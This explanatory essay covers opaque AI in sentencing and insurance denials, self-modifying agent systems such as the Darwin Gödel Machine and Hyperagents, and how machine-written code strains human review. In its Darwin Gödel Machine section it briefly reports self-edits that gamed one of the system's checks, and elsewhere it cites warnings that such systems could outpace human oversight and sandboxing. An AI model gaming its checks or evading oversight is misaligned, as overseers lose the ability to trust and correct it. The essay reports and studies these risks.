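# Self-modified AI code, opaque models, and the explanations owed to patients and defendants

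## What is opaque about an AI decision

Courts, insurers, hospitals and employers use AI systems to help them make decisions about people. These systems rely on a model, which is software that turns facts about a person into a score, a category or a recommendation. A model is opaque, or a "black box", when a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because its owner keeps it secret, because it is too complex, or both. People have long complained about opaque automated decisions, but a newer problem is that some AI systems now edit their own code, so the software behind a decision may have changed by the time anyone examines it.

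Eric Loomis was sentenced in Wisconsin after pleading guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates an offender's risk of committing another crime. COMPAS prints three bars on a scale of one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which together suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences came to eleven years, six of them in confinement. These facts come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), which also notes that the judge later said he would have passed the same sentence without the score.

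Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reports that his estate alleges the insurer relied on nH Predict, a model that predicts a discharge date by comparing a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with six million patient records. UnitedHealth denies this, and a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

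### What "why?" asks for

Loomis and the Lokken family could both ask why, and the word covers at least four different requests.

1. Which facts about me did you use?
2. Which rule did you apply to them?
3. How did the software get from the facts to its output?
4. What makes that a good reason to treat me this way?

Loomis had an answer to the first question, because his COMPAS report listed 21 questions with their answers, including how often the police had arrested him (12 times), and he could check each one. For the second, he had the judge's stated reasons for refusing probation. He had no answer to the third, because the tool's developer, Northpointe, treated how it weighed the factors as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Full disclosure of the program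 would not have settled the fourth question, whether its output belongs in a sentencing hearing. COMPAS compares a person with a group that has a similar record and does not predict what that individual will do, and the pre-sentence report warned that risk scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

In the Lokken case, the two sides are partly addressing different questions. UnitedHealth's statement cites the Medicare criteria and the plan as the rule it applied, while the estate wants to know about the software and the role it played. In March 2026 the court ordered the insurer to produce documents on how nH Predict works and on whether its makers designed it to replace physicians' decisions (National Law Review, *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims*, 2026). The documents on how it works address the third question, and those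 on what it was designed to do address much of the fourth.

Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* that whether a reply explains anything depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they hope to do with the answer. They list five correct replies to the question "Why is that car red?", from the wavelengths the paint reflects to the owner's favourite colour. A physics pupil wants to hear about the wavelengths, but a car dealer does not. On this view, telling a rejected borrower that the algorithm returned a "no" gives a reason of sorts, but it explains about as much as a parent's "because I said so". A defendant or patient usually hopes to challenge the decision, in which case the useful answer is one that bears on a ground of challenge open to them.

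### Code, weights and scaffold

"The software" can also include both source code and weights. *Source code* is the text that programmers write and computers execute. In a simple scoring tool, the code may contain the entire rule. In a neural network, the kind of model behind image recognition and chatbots, the code mostly describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers, and the model's behaviour depends on the values of those numbers, called *weights*. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs fit a set of examples, and nobody writes them down as readable rules. A defendant who obtained the code without the weights would know how the arithmetic is done but couldn't work out the result.

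The *scaffold* is the ordinary program around a model. It consists of the prompts (standing instructions in plain language), the tools the model can call, the memory it keeps between steps, and the control flow that fixes which step comes next. People easily overlook it because they tend to speak of "the AI" as if it were the model alone. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on what can be concluded from test results, includes model updates, revised prompts and changes to the documents a system searches among the changes that call for earlier evidence about the system to be reconsidered. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, add decision thresholds, data pipelines and user interfaces to the list. Examining only the model therefore leaves out other parts of the system that helped decide the case.

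### A model small enough to check

Real models are mostly too secret or too large for a reader to verify by hand, so an invented one is useful. Suppose that a court's scoring tool takes three yes/no facts about a defendant: A, a missed court date; B, being under 25; C, having no fixed address. Each letter stands for 1 if the fact holds and 0 if it does not. Version 1 of the tool computes

Score = 10 + 20A + 10B + 10C + 20AC

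and prints "high risk" for any score of 50 or more. The last term adds 20 points only when A and C hold together. No court uses this formula, and its numbers come from no data. Its one merit is that anybody can read it, which means that anybody can test an explanation of its output against what it really does. With three yes/no facts there are eight possible defendants:

| Missed court date (A) | Under 25 (B) | No fixed address (C) | Score | Output |
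|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 10 | not high |
| no | yes | no | 20 | not high |
| no | no | yes | 20 | not high |
| no | yes | yes | 30 | not high |
| yes | no | no | 30 | not high |
| yes | yes | no | 40 | not high |
| yes | no | yes | 60 | high risk |
| yes | yes | yes | 70 | high risk |

The defendant in the example, shown in the bottom row, is 22, has missed a court date and has no fixed address, so she scores 10 + 20 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 70. The multipliers in the formula act as weights, while the cut-off of 50 is part of the surrounding program. Lowering the cut-off to 40 would make a housed 22-year-old with one missed court date high risk without changing the formula.

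### Being open, being readable, being explained, being audited

People in this debate tend to confuse four terms. *Transparency* means that the people concerned can get access to the code, the weights, the inputs and the records. *Interpretability* means that the model is simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. An *explanation* is somebody's account of an output, given to somebody else. An *audit* is an examination of a system against a stated standard by someone other than its maker or operator.

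Any of these can occur without the others. If a company published every weight of a large neural network, the network would be transparent but still unreadable. The formula above would remain interpretable even if its owner kept it secret. An audit requires neither transparency nor interpretability, since an auditor can work from outputs alone. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, gave language models from five providers the same startup pitch, varied only the founder's name and university, and recorded whether and how much each model would invest. Founders from elite universities received more in all 16 runs. This is solid evidence of bias, obtained without looking inside a model, but it would be of limited use to one rejected founder because it describes a pattern over many cases and doesn't show what decided hers.

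The same gap separates an explanation of one decision from an account of the whole model. The sum that ends in 70 covers one defendant, while the table covers everyone the tool could score and shows things that no single row can, such as that age never tips anybody into the high-risk group. Such tables quickly become impractical. If each of the 21 questions in Loomis's report had allowed only a yes or a no, the full table would have had more than two million rows. One might also want to know how the model got its weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes "prediction opacity", not understanding what a trained model does, from "learning opacity", not understanding how training produced it. The formula has no learning opacity, since somebody made it up. A defendant's most pressing question is normally about the prediction, but a person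 who suspects that a model absorbed an old prejudice from its data is asking about the learning.

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output. Suppose that a clerk tells the defendant, "You came out as high risk because you are young and you missed a court date." Both facts are correct and both raised her score, but the row with only those two facts stands at 40, below the line. The missed date and the lack of an address together put her over it, and her age made no difference to the output. The clerk's explanation could harm her, because she might spend her hearing arguing about her youth and never mention that she has since signed a lease.

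With a readable model, the mistake takes a minute to find. An opaque model has no table to look at, so people turn to *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the decision, often by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. Some of these methods give each input a share of the score. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that such methods only approximate the model's reasoning and so may supply rationalisations instead of explanations. He cites experiments in which they gave reassuring accounts of untrained models. Besold and Uckelman hold that a practical explanation need not be strictly true, so long as it approximates the truth. That standard may be good enough for many everyday purposes, but it is risky for someone contesting a decision. The clerk's sentence is also approximately true, since it names two real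 inputs and gets the direction of both right. Its only error is about which facts decided the outcome, which is what she needed to know.

### Where the opacity comes from

The standard classification of the causes of opacity comes from a 2016 article by Jenna Burrell. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises it, she distinguished deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not), and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin uses a shorter list, in which a model is a black box because it is proprietary or too complicated. Technical illiteracy is worth keeping as a separcategory here because hardly any defendants or patients can read code, and the remedy for that is different from the remedy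 for a trade secret.

She sorted the causes because each calls for its own response. An order to disclose can end secrecy, which *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) calls "shallow" opacity because it depends on who holds power, not on the mathematics. Lack of skill calls for an expert and the money to pay one. Scale and complexity are harder to overcome. Hatherley points out that a diagnostic network may contain millions of weights, far more than anyone can hold in mind, so a doctor who inspected them would learn nothing about its reasoning. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that even people who understand how such a machine works may be unable to interrogate all of it. A defendant can therefore win disclosure, hire a good expert, and find that the expert cannot say much. It is impossible to know how far that would have happened in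 Loomis's case, because the scoring was secret and nobody outside the company could tell how complicated it was.

For systems that change, the list needs a fourth entry, because the program in use may no longer be the one that somebody examined. Hatherley describes a closely related problem, *update opacity*, in which even an expert cannot say why two versions of a system give different outputs for the same inputs. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details into a diagnostic system and gets one diagnosis. The developer then updates the system, and a second patient, identical in every relevant respect, gets a different diagnosis. The newer version is not necessarily better, so the doctor cannot simply trust the latest output. Ferrario and Hatherley describe several reasons why people who rely on a system may not know how it has changed. Sometimes nobody kept usable records. Sometimes the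 records are in technical files that a clinician has no time to open during acute care, or opens but cannot use.

Hatherley classes update opacity as a form of the ordinary difficulty of seeing why a model gives the output it does. The fourth entry has to be somewhat wider, because it can affect a model that is fully readable. Suppose the court's tool gave the defendant a score of 70 in March, and by June someone had replaced the formula without keeping a copy of the old one. The June formula is not secret or complex, and anyone can read it, but she still cannot find out why she scored 70. She would need the March formula for that, so it matters whether a system has a *lineage*, a recorded sequence of the versions from which the running program descends.

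Outside examinations go out of date in the same way. Facchini describes an audit result as a claim tied to a date, about something the provider controls, and found that the one model still offered under its old name a year later showed a significantly different pattern of bias. The Wisconsin Supreme Court raised a similar problem in 2016, when it noted that tools such as COMPAS keep changing and warned that users must keep re-checking them as populations shift. The court had in mind changes made by people. It could in principle call the engineer behind an ordinary update as a witness. With *self-modification*, where a system changes its own scaffold, training code or weights and keeps the change for later runs, there may be no such engineer.

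## How a system comes to rewrite its own code

Engineers use "self-modification" to mean at least four different processes. How much an outsider can later learn from the code depends on which one took place. The invented court tool, with its score of 10 + 20A + 10B + 10C + 20AC and cut-off of 50, can illustrate all of them.

### Four kinds of self-modification

A program can alter its own instructions while it runs, because computers hold instructions in memory alongside data and a program can overwrite both. The court tool might replace the 20 in front of A with a 30 halfway through a morning's cases, while the file on the vendor's disk still contained a 20. Someone reading that file could see the starting formula and the rule for changing it, but would need a record of the memory to know which formula was used to score a particular defendant. The idea is old. *Self-Improvements in Modern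 Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that could generate, modify and test its own problem-solving rules. It relied heavily on its user to interpret the output and remove unproductive rules.

An *agent* is a language model placed in a loop with tools, so that it can read files, run commands, look at the results and try again. Since its scaffold consists largely of ordinary files, an agent with permission to write to them can change the program that will run it next time. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, regard this as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, and point out that outsiders can inspect the scaffold. If the court tool were part of an agent's scaffold and the agent lowered the cut-off from 50 to 40, anyone with both versions of the file could find the change. They would learn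 nothing about the language model inside the agent, because the edit did not change its weights.

A model can also write the code that trains or surrounds its successor. Suppose a language model writes a program that fits the court tool's multipliers to ten years of old cases. A reader could see which cases the program used and which outcome the multipliers are meant to predict, but the multipliers only appear once somebody runs it. That hardly matters for a formula with five numbers, because the reader can look at the numbers too. For a neural network with millions of weights, the training code may be the last thing in the process that a person can read.

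Finally, weights can keep updating in use. Suppose the court tool stores its multipliers in a data file and adds 1 to the multiplier for A whenever a defendant who had missed a court date misses another. After ten such cases, the multiplier has risen from 20 to 30. A housed 22-year-old with one missed date now scores 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 instead of 40, and the tool prints "high risk". The source code is the same before and after, because it included the instruction to update from the start. Only dated copies of the weights would show the change. In language models, a version of this called *test-time training* changes the weights in response to the current query or session. Chen and colleagues note that these updates last for a session, whereas changes to a scaffold accumulate indefinitely. An update discarded after the session is not self-modification if that means a change kept for later runs,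 but it could still affect a decision made during the session and leave nothing to examine.

Ren and colleagues find that changes to the scaffold are typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, add that deeper changes can influence more decisions, and that their effects are harder to trace back to them. Stored notes and tools are the shallowest layer, followed by control flow and then weights. They also find that emerging products tend to change the parts that people can inspect. Most of what follows therefore concerns scaffolds, where people have the best chance of inspecting a change.

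### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that edits its own scaffold, the program around its language model. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proof. It starts with one coding agent, a small Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing files and replacing their entire contents. The system then repeats a cycle of editing and testing, adding working agents to an archive.

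1. It chooses a parent from the archive at random, with odds that favour agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed, and describes one general improvement, in the form programmers use to report an issue.
3. The parent receives this description as a programming task and carries it out on its own Python code, which produces a new agent.
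4. The new agent attempts ten test tasks. If it can still edit code it goes on to 50 more, and the strongest agents face a longer test.
5. The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It does not have to beat its parent.

The odds in the first step come from a short formula. Let α be the share of test tasks an agent has solved and n the number of its working children. Its weight in the draw is

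w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is w divided by the sum of all the agents' weights. (The w here is a lottery weight and has nothing to do with the weights of a neural network.) An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves 20% gets about 0.047, so the better one is roughly ten times as likely to become a parent. Once it has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are almost level. The rule gives weaker agents a chance because a change that lowers the score may prepare the ground for a better one. The line of descent that led to the best agent included two versions that scored below their parents.

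The second step involves less self-modification than the name suggests. In the paper's main text, the parent analyses its own logs, but according to an appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, did this in the experiments. As a side effect, every edit starts from a written request in plain language, so a reader can compare the code with its stated purpose.

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. These results are from 2025 and used models of that time. The SWE-bench scores come from a subset of at most 200 tasks. The best human-built open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000.

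Only part of the gain came from the system getting better at editing itself. In a control experiment, the original agent did all the editing instead of its improved descendants, and the best score still reached 39.0% on SWE-bench. This suggests that about 19 of the 30 points gained came from repeated trial and selection and the other 11 from better self-editing. The split is rough because the headline SWE-bench result comes from a single run. Removing the archive, so that each new agent replaced the last, reduced the score more, to 23.0%.

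The edits are easy to describe. The system learned to view a file by line numbers, to replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. But even someone who had read all of the evolved scaffold's code could not have predicted how well the agent would do without knowing which model it called. In another experiment, the best agent from the SWE-bench run kept the same scaffold and solved 50.0% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33.0% with OpenAI's o3-mini, and 59.5% with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

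The language model's weights stayed frozen throughout. The agents also could not change how parents were chosen or how the archive was maintained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents could rewrite their own training scripts, but leave this to future work. The archive records the system's full lineage. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, says in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that this record exposed edits that had gamed one of the system's checks.

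### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter the step that turned logs into proposals. People had written that step for programming, so it was of little help with anything else. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made it editable in *Hyperagents*. A *hyperagent* is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

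In practice, "any part" covered the prompts, the tools, the memory, the error handling, the control flow, and the number of calls to the language model. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the language model, the task data, the scoring method, the number of iterations, or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers fixed these for safety, to prevent the agents from gaming their evaluation, and to keep runs comparable. In a side experiment, they let the agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The resulting agents averaged 0.491 on the test tasks, against 0.428 with random selection and 0.532 with the handwritten rule, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

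On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the earlier system, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full set. A better test of the editable step is whether skill at proposing changes carries over to an unfamiliar task. The researchers took meta agents that had evolved on two other jobs, froze them, and gave each one 50 attempts to build a grader for mathematical olympiad solutions. Starting from the original task agent, which scored zero, they typically gained 0.62 in accuracy. When the researchers transferred only the evolved task agents and kept the original meta agent, the typical gain was 0.10, though the uncertainty range extended to 0.56. Most of what carried over therefore seems to be the ability to make useful changes. The 0.62 gain somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the original task agent scored zero for failing to give its answers in the required format, and learning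 the format was part of the improvement.

In one of those other jobs, which resembles a decision about a person, the agent read a research paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. According to the system's notes from one run, generation 55 accepted 25% of the papers and matched the real decisions 63% of the time, while generation 66 accepted 94% and matched 52%. Generation 55 could easily have rejected a borderline paper that generation 66 accepted. According to the same notes, the swing came from a few words in a prompt, including the phrase "critical yet fair", which had made the agent too lenient. This is the system's own diagnosis, but if it is right, someone could have read the entire edit without guessing its effect.

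### How much code AI now writes

AI developers also report that their models write much of the companies' code, so a model can help to build its successor. Chen and colleagues report that in May 2026 Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code (code accepted into the company's main programs) at over 80%. The prospectus for the company's stock-market listing puts Claude's share of code contributions in September 2026 at over 90%, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). The prospectus also states that Claude helps to run experiments, prepare training data, review code and carry out safety audits. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave that figure on 22 April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve the code.

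These figures are all self-reported, and they do not measure the same thing. Infobae points out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line or a whole set of changes, or disclose how much of the code went into use without human editing. Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that no third party has verified several of its operating figures. It also sells a coding agent, and a high number helps advertise that product.

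The share of code that AI writes also doesn't measure its share of the decisions, since a person may have specified and approved every line. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to control. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a September 2026 Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, gives the company's estimate, also an internal figure, that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from effectively nothing at the start of the year.

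Less is known about everyone else. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes concludes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

### Routes into courts and hospitals

None of the self-editing systems described above decides anything about a defendant or a patient. Ren and colleagues review applications of self-improving agents in software engineering, web navigation, games, scientific discovery, robotics and general computer use, but have no chapter on courts or hospitals. That omission is only weak evidence that no such system exists there, because a research survey may never cover a commercial product. Even without a self-editing agent, AI can change the software used to make a decision.

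One way is through the vendor's programmers. A company that sells risk scores or discharge predictions may use a coding agent to write a new data pipeline or adjust a threshold. Zhou and colleagues would not count this as self-modification, because the agent has changed the company's product and not itself. The result is ordinary source code that an engineer should have approved, though someone who approved a line may know less about why it is there than someone who wrote it. The figures from Google and Anthropic do not show how common this is among the vendors that courts and hospitals use.

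A system can also change through retraining after approval. For example, a developer may retrain a diagnostic model on newer patients after a hospital has tested and accepted it. This can produce the update opacity that Hatherley describes without any change to the source code, as with the court tool's drifting multiplier. If a tool is built on another company's language model, that company may also replace the model while the vendor's own files stay the same. A patient who wanted to know what had assessed her in March would then need both the vendor's copy of the scaffold and the model provider's record of which weights were in use that day.

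## Is rewritten code harder to read and review?

Even if the patient obtains both records, the vendor's scaffold and the provider's note of which weights were running, she still needs someone who can read the code. The code may become harder to read as machines do more of the editing.

1. A reviewer relies on knowing what the author of a change meant it to do.
2. Repeated machine edits lose that intent and make the program more complicated.
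3. The edits arrive faster than people can read them.
4. Review therefore gets weaker, and changes that nobody understands end up in programs that people depend on.

Researchers who build self-editing systems share some of this concern. In discussing the safety of hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues list the "potential to evolve faster than human oversight" and warn that safeguards such as sandboxing (running an agent in a sealed-off environment) may come under strain as the systems grow more capable. An appendix to *Darwin Gödel Machine* expresses confidence that the experiments were never unsafe, but adds that "scaled up versions of it could be". These warnings are about future systems and don't measure how hard the existing code was to read.

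### What the author meant

In most software teams, a programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, a proposal that colleagues can read, question and approve before it joins the main program. Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, describe the reviewer's job as reconstructing a colleague's intent and weighing it against the rest of the project. They argue that a language model "cannot be interrogated about its intent". It will answer if asked, but it may make up the reasoning after writing the code.

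Researchers held workshops with 17 practitioners who had reviewed AI-written changes spanning several files. Their complaints fell into 12 topics, and the two most common were broken code (13 mentions) and code that did not match what the developer wanted (8). When participants voted on which groups of problems were dangerous, 12 of the 17 votes went to problems of trust. These are the opinions of a small, selected group, and the workshops did not compare AI-written changes with human ones.

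The first premise is plausible, but machine editing does not always remove the author's intent. Heander and colleagues point out that the reviewer is often also the co-author, who asked for the change and knows why. The written requests in the Darwin Gödel Machine also record a purpose for each edit. But a self-editing system lacks a person who had the intention and can answer a follow-up question, such as whether anyone had considered defendants with no fixed address. A programmer who left the vendor five years ago can't easily answer that either, so the difference is one of degree.

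### Whether machine edits complicate a program

In short functions, machine-written code looks about as readable overall as human code, according to *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026). The study compared code from five language models with human code from before 2022 on 2,735 Python tasks. The models' code had faults of its own, including needlessly complex structures and redundant comments. A scoring model, not human readers, rated overall readability. Each function was new, so the study cannot show how repeated editing affects readability.

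Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying rewriting in *code_transformed*. They gave language models problems from programming contests, sometimes with a working human solution to revise. One of their measures was *cyclomatic complexity*, which counts the independent routes through code and rises with every "if" or loop. In Python, models that started from scratch wrote more complex code than people, but their revisions of human solutions tended to be more concise on some measures. In C and C++, nearly all the models wrote less complex code than people. Machine editing therefore does not generally add complexity, at least over a single revision by models now more than a year old.

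Duplication is a better-supported complaint. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, examined 617 pull requests in one busy open-source project. They scored each by how closely one of its new functions resembled existing code, using the closest match. The average was 0.2867 for AI agents and 0.1532 for people, while traditional complexity measures hardly differed. A program with two copies of the same rule is harder to audit, because a reader who checks one may not know about the other. If the court tool's cut-off appeared in two places, somebody could correct only one and leave some defendants under the old number.

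Simple code can cause trouble too. An agent asked to tidy the invented court tool could replace the whole formula with one instruction: print "high risk" if A (a missed court date) and C (no fixed address) are both true. This would give the right output for all eight possible defendants and score better on most complexity measures. But the code would no longer contain the score or show that age once counted. If the court later lowered the cut-off to 40, a programmer could update the original by changing one number, but the tidied version has no cut-off to change.

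In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method called CodeThread to look for hidden problems of this kind. They took 1,377 tasks from real software projects, deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the project's existing tests and did not already solve the next task. The agent then attempted the next task twice, starting once from its own rewrite and once from the original human code.

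In 12 of the 16 comparisons (four models on four collections of tasks), the agent solved fewer tasks when it built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, on tasks from professional codebases that often required edits to several files. The largest gain, 6.2 points, was measured on only 16 tasks. Each model attempted each task once per condition, so the smaller gaps could be noise, but the overall direction is fairly consistent.

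Standard complexity measures generally did not explain which rewrites caused trouble. Trouble was most clearly associated with small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, the size of the later edit, and the difficulty of the task. Differences in input checks and error handling are easy to overlook. Suppose a clerk leaves the address box blank for a housed 22-year-old who has missed a court date. One version of the court tool stops until the clerk fills in the box. Another treats the blank as "no fixed address" and gives him a score of 70 instead of 40. Both versions produce the same score for every completed form, and a reviewer who studied only the formula would find nothing wrong.

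Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, seem at first to contradict this. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes each, taken from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from its own. Across 1,996 such pairs of attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own work.

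The researchers then looked for the cause of the loss. In two-thirds of cases, the code that the agent inherited from itself already failed tests, hidden from the agent, for earlier changes. When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents in these cases did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to +6.1, so the study found no clear difference. On this evidence, the main problem with agent code is that some of it is wrong, and correct agent code is no harder to build on.

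Both results can be true, because "passes the tests" means something different in each study. CodeThread used each project's existing tests, which may barely cover blank boxes and other odd inputs. SWE-Maintain used tests that the researchers had checked against the written requirements of each earlier change. SWE-Maintain's projects were also small. Half had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python, and a developer's change typically touched one file, whereas CodeThread found its largest drop on bigger, multi-file tasks. A hidden difference in error handling probably matters more when many other parts of a program depend on it. This explanation is inferred from the two studies' designs, and nobody has run both methods on the same projects to check it.

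For an auditor, the more serious limitation is that both studies measured how well later *agents* worked with the code. Patel and colleagues didn't study people working on agent code because that would have meant recruiting many developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites one controlled experiment that did involve people, which found no penalty when developers extended code that others had written with AI help. But an auditor may have to say what the whole program does to a particular person, whereas a developer can often add a feature without understanding the rest of the program.

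How long code survives without modification is an ambiguous measure of readability, because programmers might quickly replace code they cannot follow, but they also leave code alone when they are afraid to touch it. The results can also depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 854,139 lines. For Devin, an agent that works without supervision, 15 of 22 analyses showed its code being modified sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence, but only 3 did after the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. Code from supervised agents tended to last longer than human code.

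### More changes than readers

The evidence for the third premise is stronger. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The total volume more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

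The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. People also commented on a smaller share of the pull requests they reviewed. Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to about 21% of the total, while those approved without comment stayed at around half.

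Despite this, quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had caught little, or the automated reviewers were good enough. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss some defects. The measures also depend on somebody noticing a problem. A customer complains when a web page stops loading, but if an edit made the court tool treat blank boxes as homelessness, the court would receive a plausible number and no error message.

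This was one company, which the researchers describe as unusually favourable to AI, and its experience may not apply to a vendor of medical or court software, but there are signs of the same pressure elsewhere. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests people made with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) commonly used AI to understand a change or guide their review of it (79%), and the interviews suggest that rising volume may be one reason. A person who signs an approval may therefore have read an AI-generated summary of the change, which was itself made by AI.

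At the AI companies, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also analyzed leading open-source AI projects and found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If those people couldn't, any release that depended on the work would have to wait. Such a rule would at least distinguish understanding a change from approving it, which a count of completed reviews cannot do.

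### How well people judge what they read

More time for reviewers would help only if they can spot mistakes. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on *assertions*, short statements in code about what must be true of a program's result. For the court tool, "everyone marked high risk has missed a court date" would be a correct assertion, but "everyone marked high risk is under 25" would be incorrect because it fails for an older defendant with a missed date and no address.

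The programmers saw a short function with an AI-written assertion and judged whether the assertion was correct. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was around four out of five in both cases. Adding a plain-language explanation of the assertion did not help overall. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgements than good ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did.

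These results don't show whether machine-written code is harder to check, because the experiment had no human-written assertions for comparison. They do show that a person can read a few lines carefully, feel sure about them and still miss the error. Reviewers may also be less inclined to object to AI code. Huang and colleagues ran review comments through software that classifies emotion and found less anger and disgust towards AI pull requests than towards human ones. They suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less wary, but reviewers may instead see no point in expressing anger at a machine.

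### What a change history can and cannot tell

One advantage of a self-editing system over much human software is that it can automatically keep its full lineage. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine that stores its agents in a family tree, with the source code and test record of each. An agent can revise itself after studying one of its own failures, comparing its performance on two tasks, or looking at how an agent from another branch handled the same task. In the last case, it adapts the idea to its own code rather than pasting in the other agent's files, so every version still has a single parent to compare it with.

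This leaves the reader with much less to review than the size of the archive suggests. To find out how the current program came about, she can follow the edits along one line of descent and ignore the failed branches. For an edit inspired by another branch, she would also need the log of the agent that inspired it, because the code would not show where the idea came from. The system raised one model's score on the Polyglot programming exercises from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. Every edit behind that gain is in files that a person can open, but the score does not show whether an outsider could understand them.

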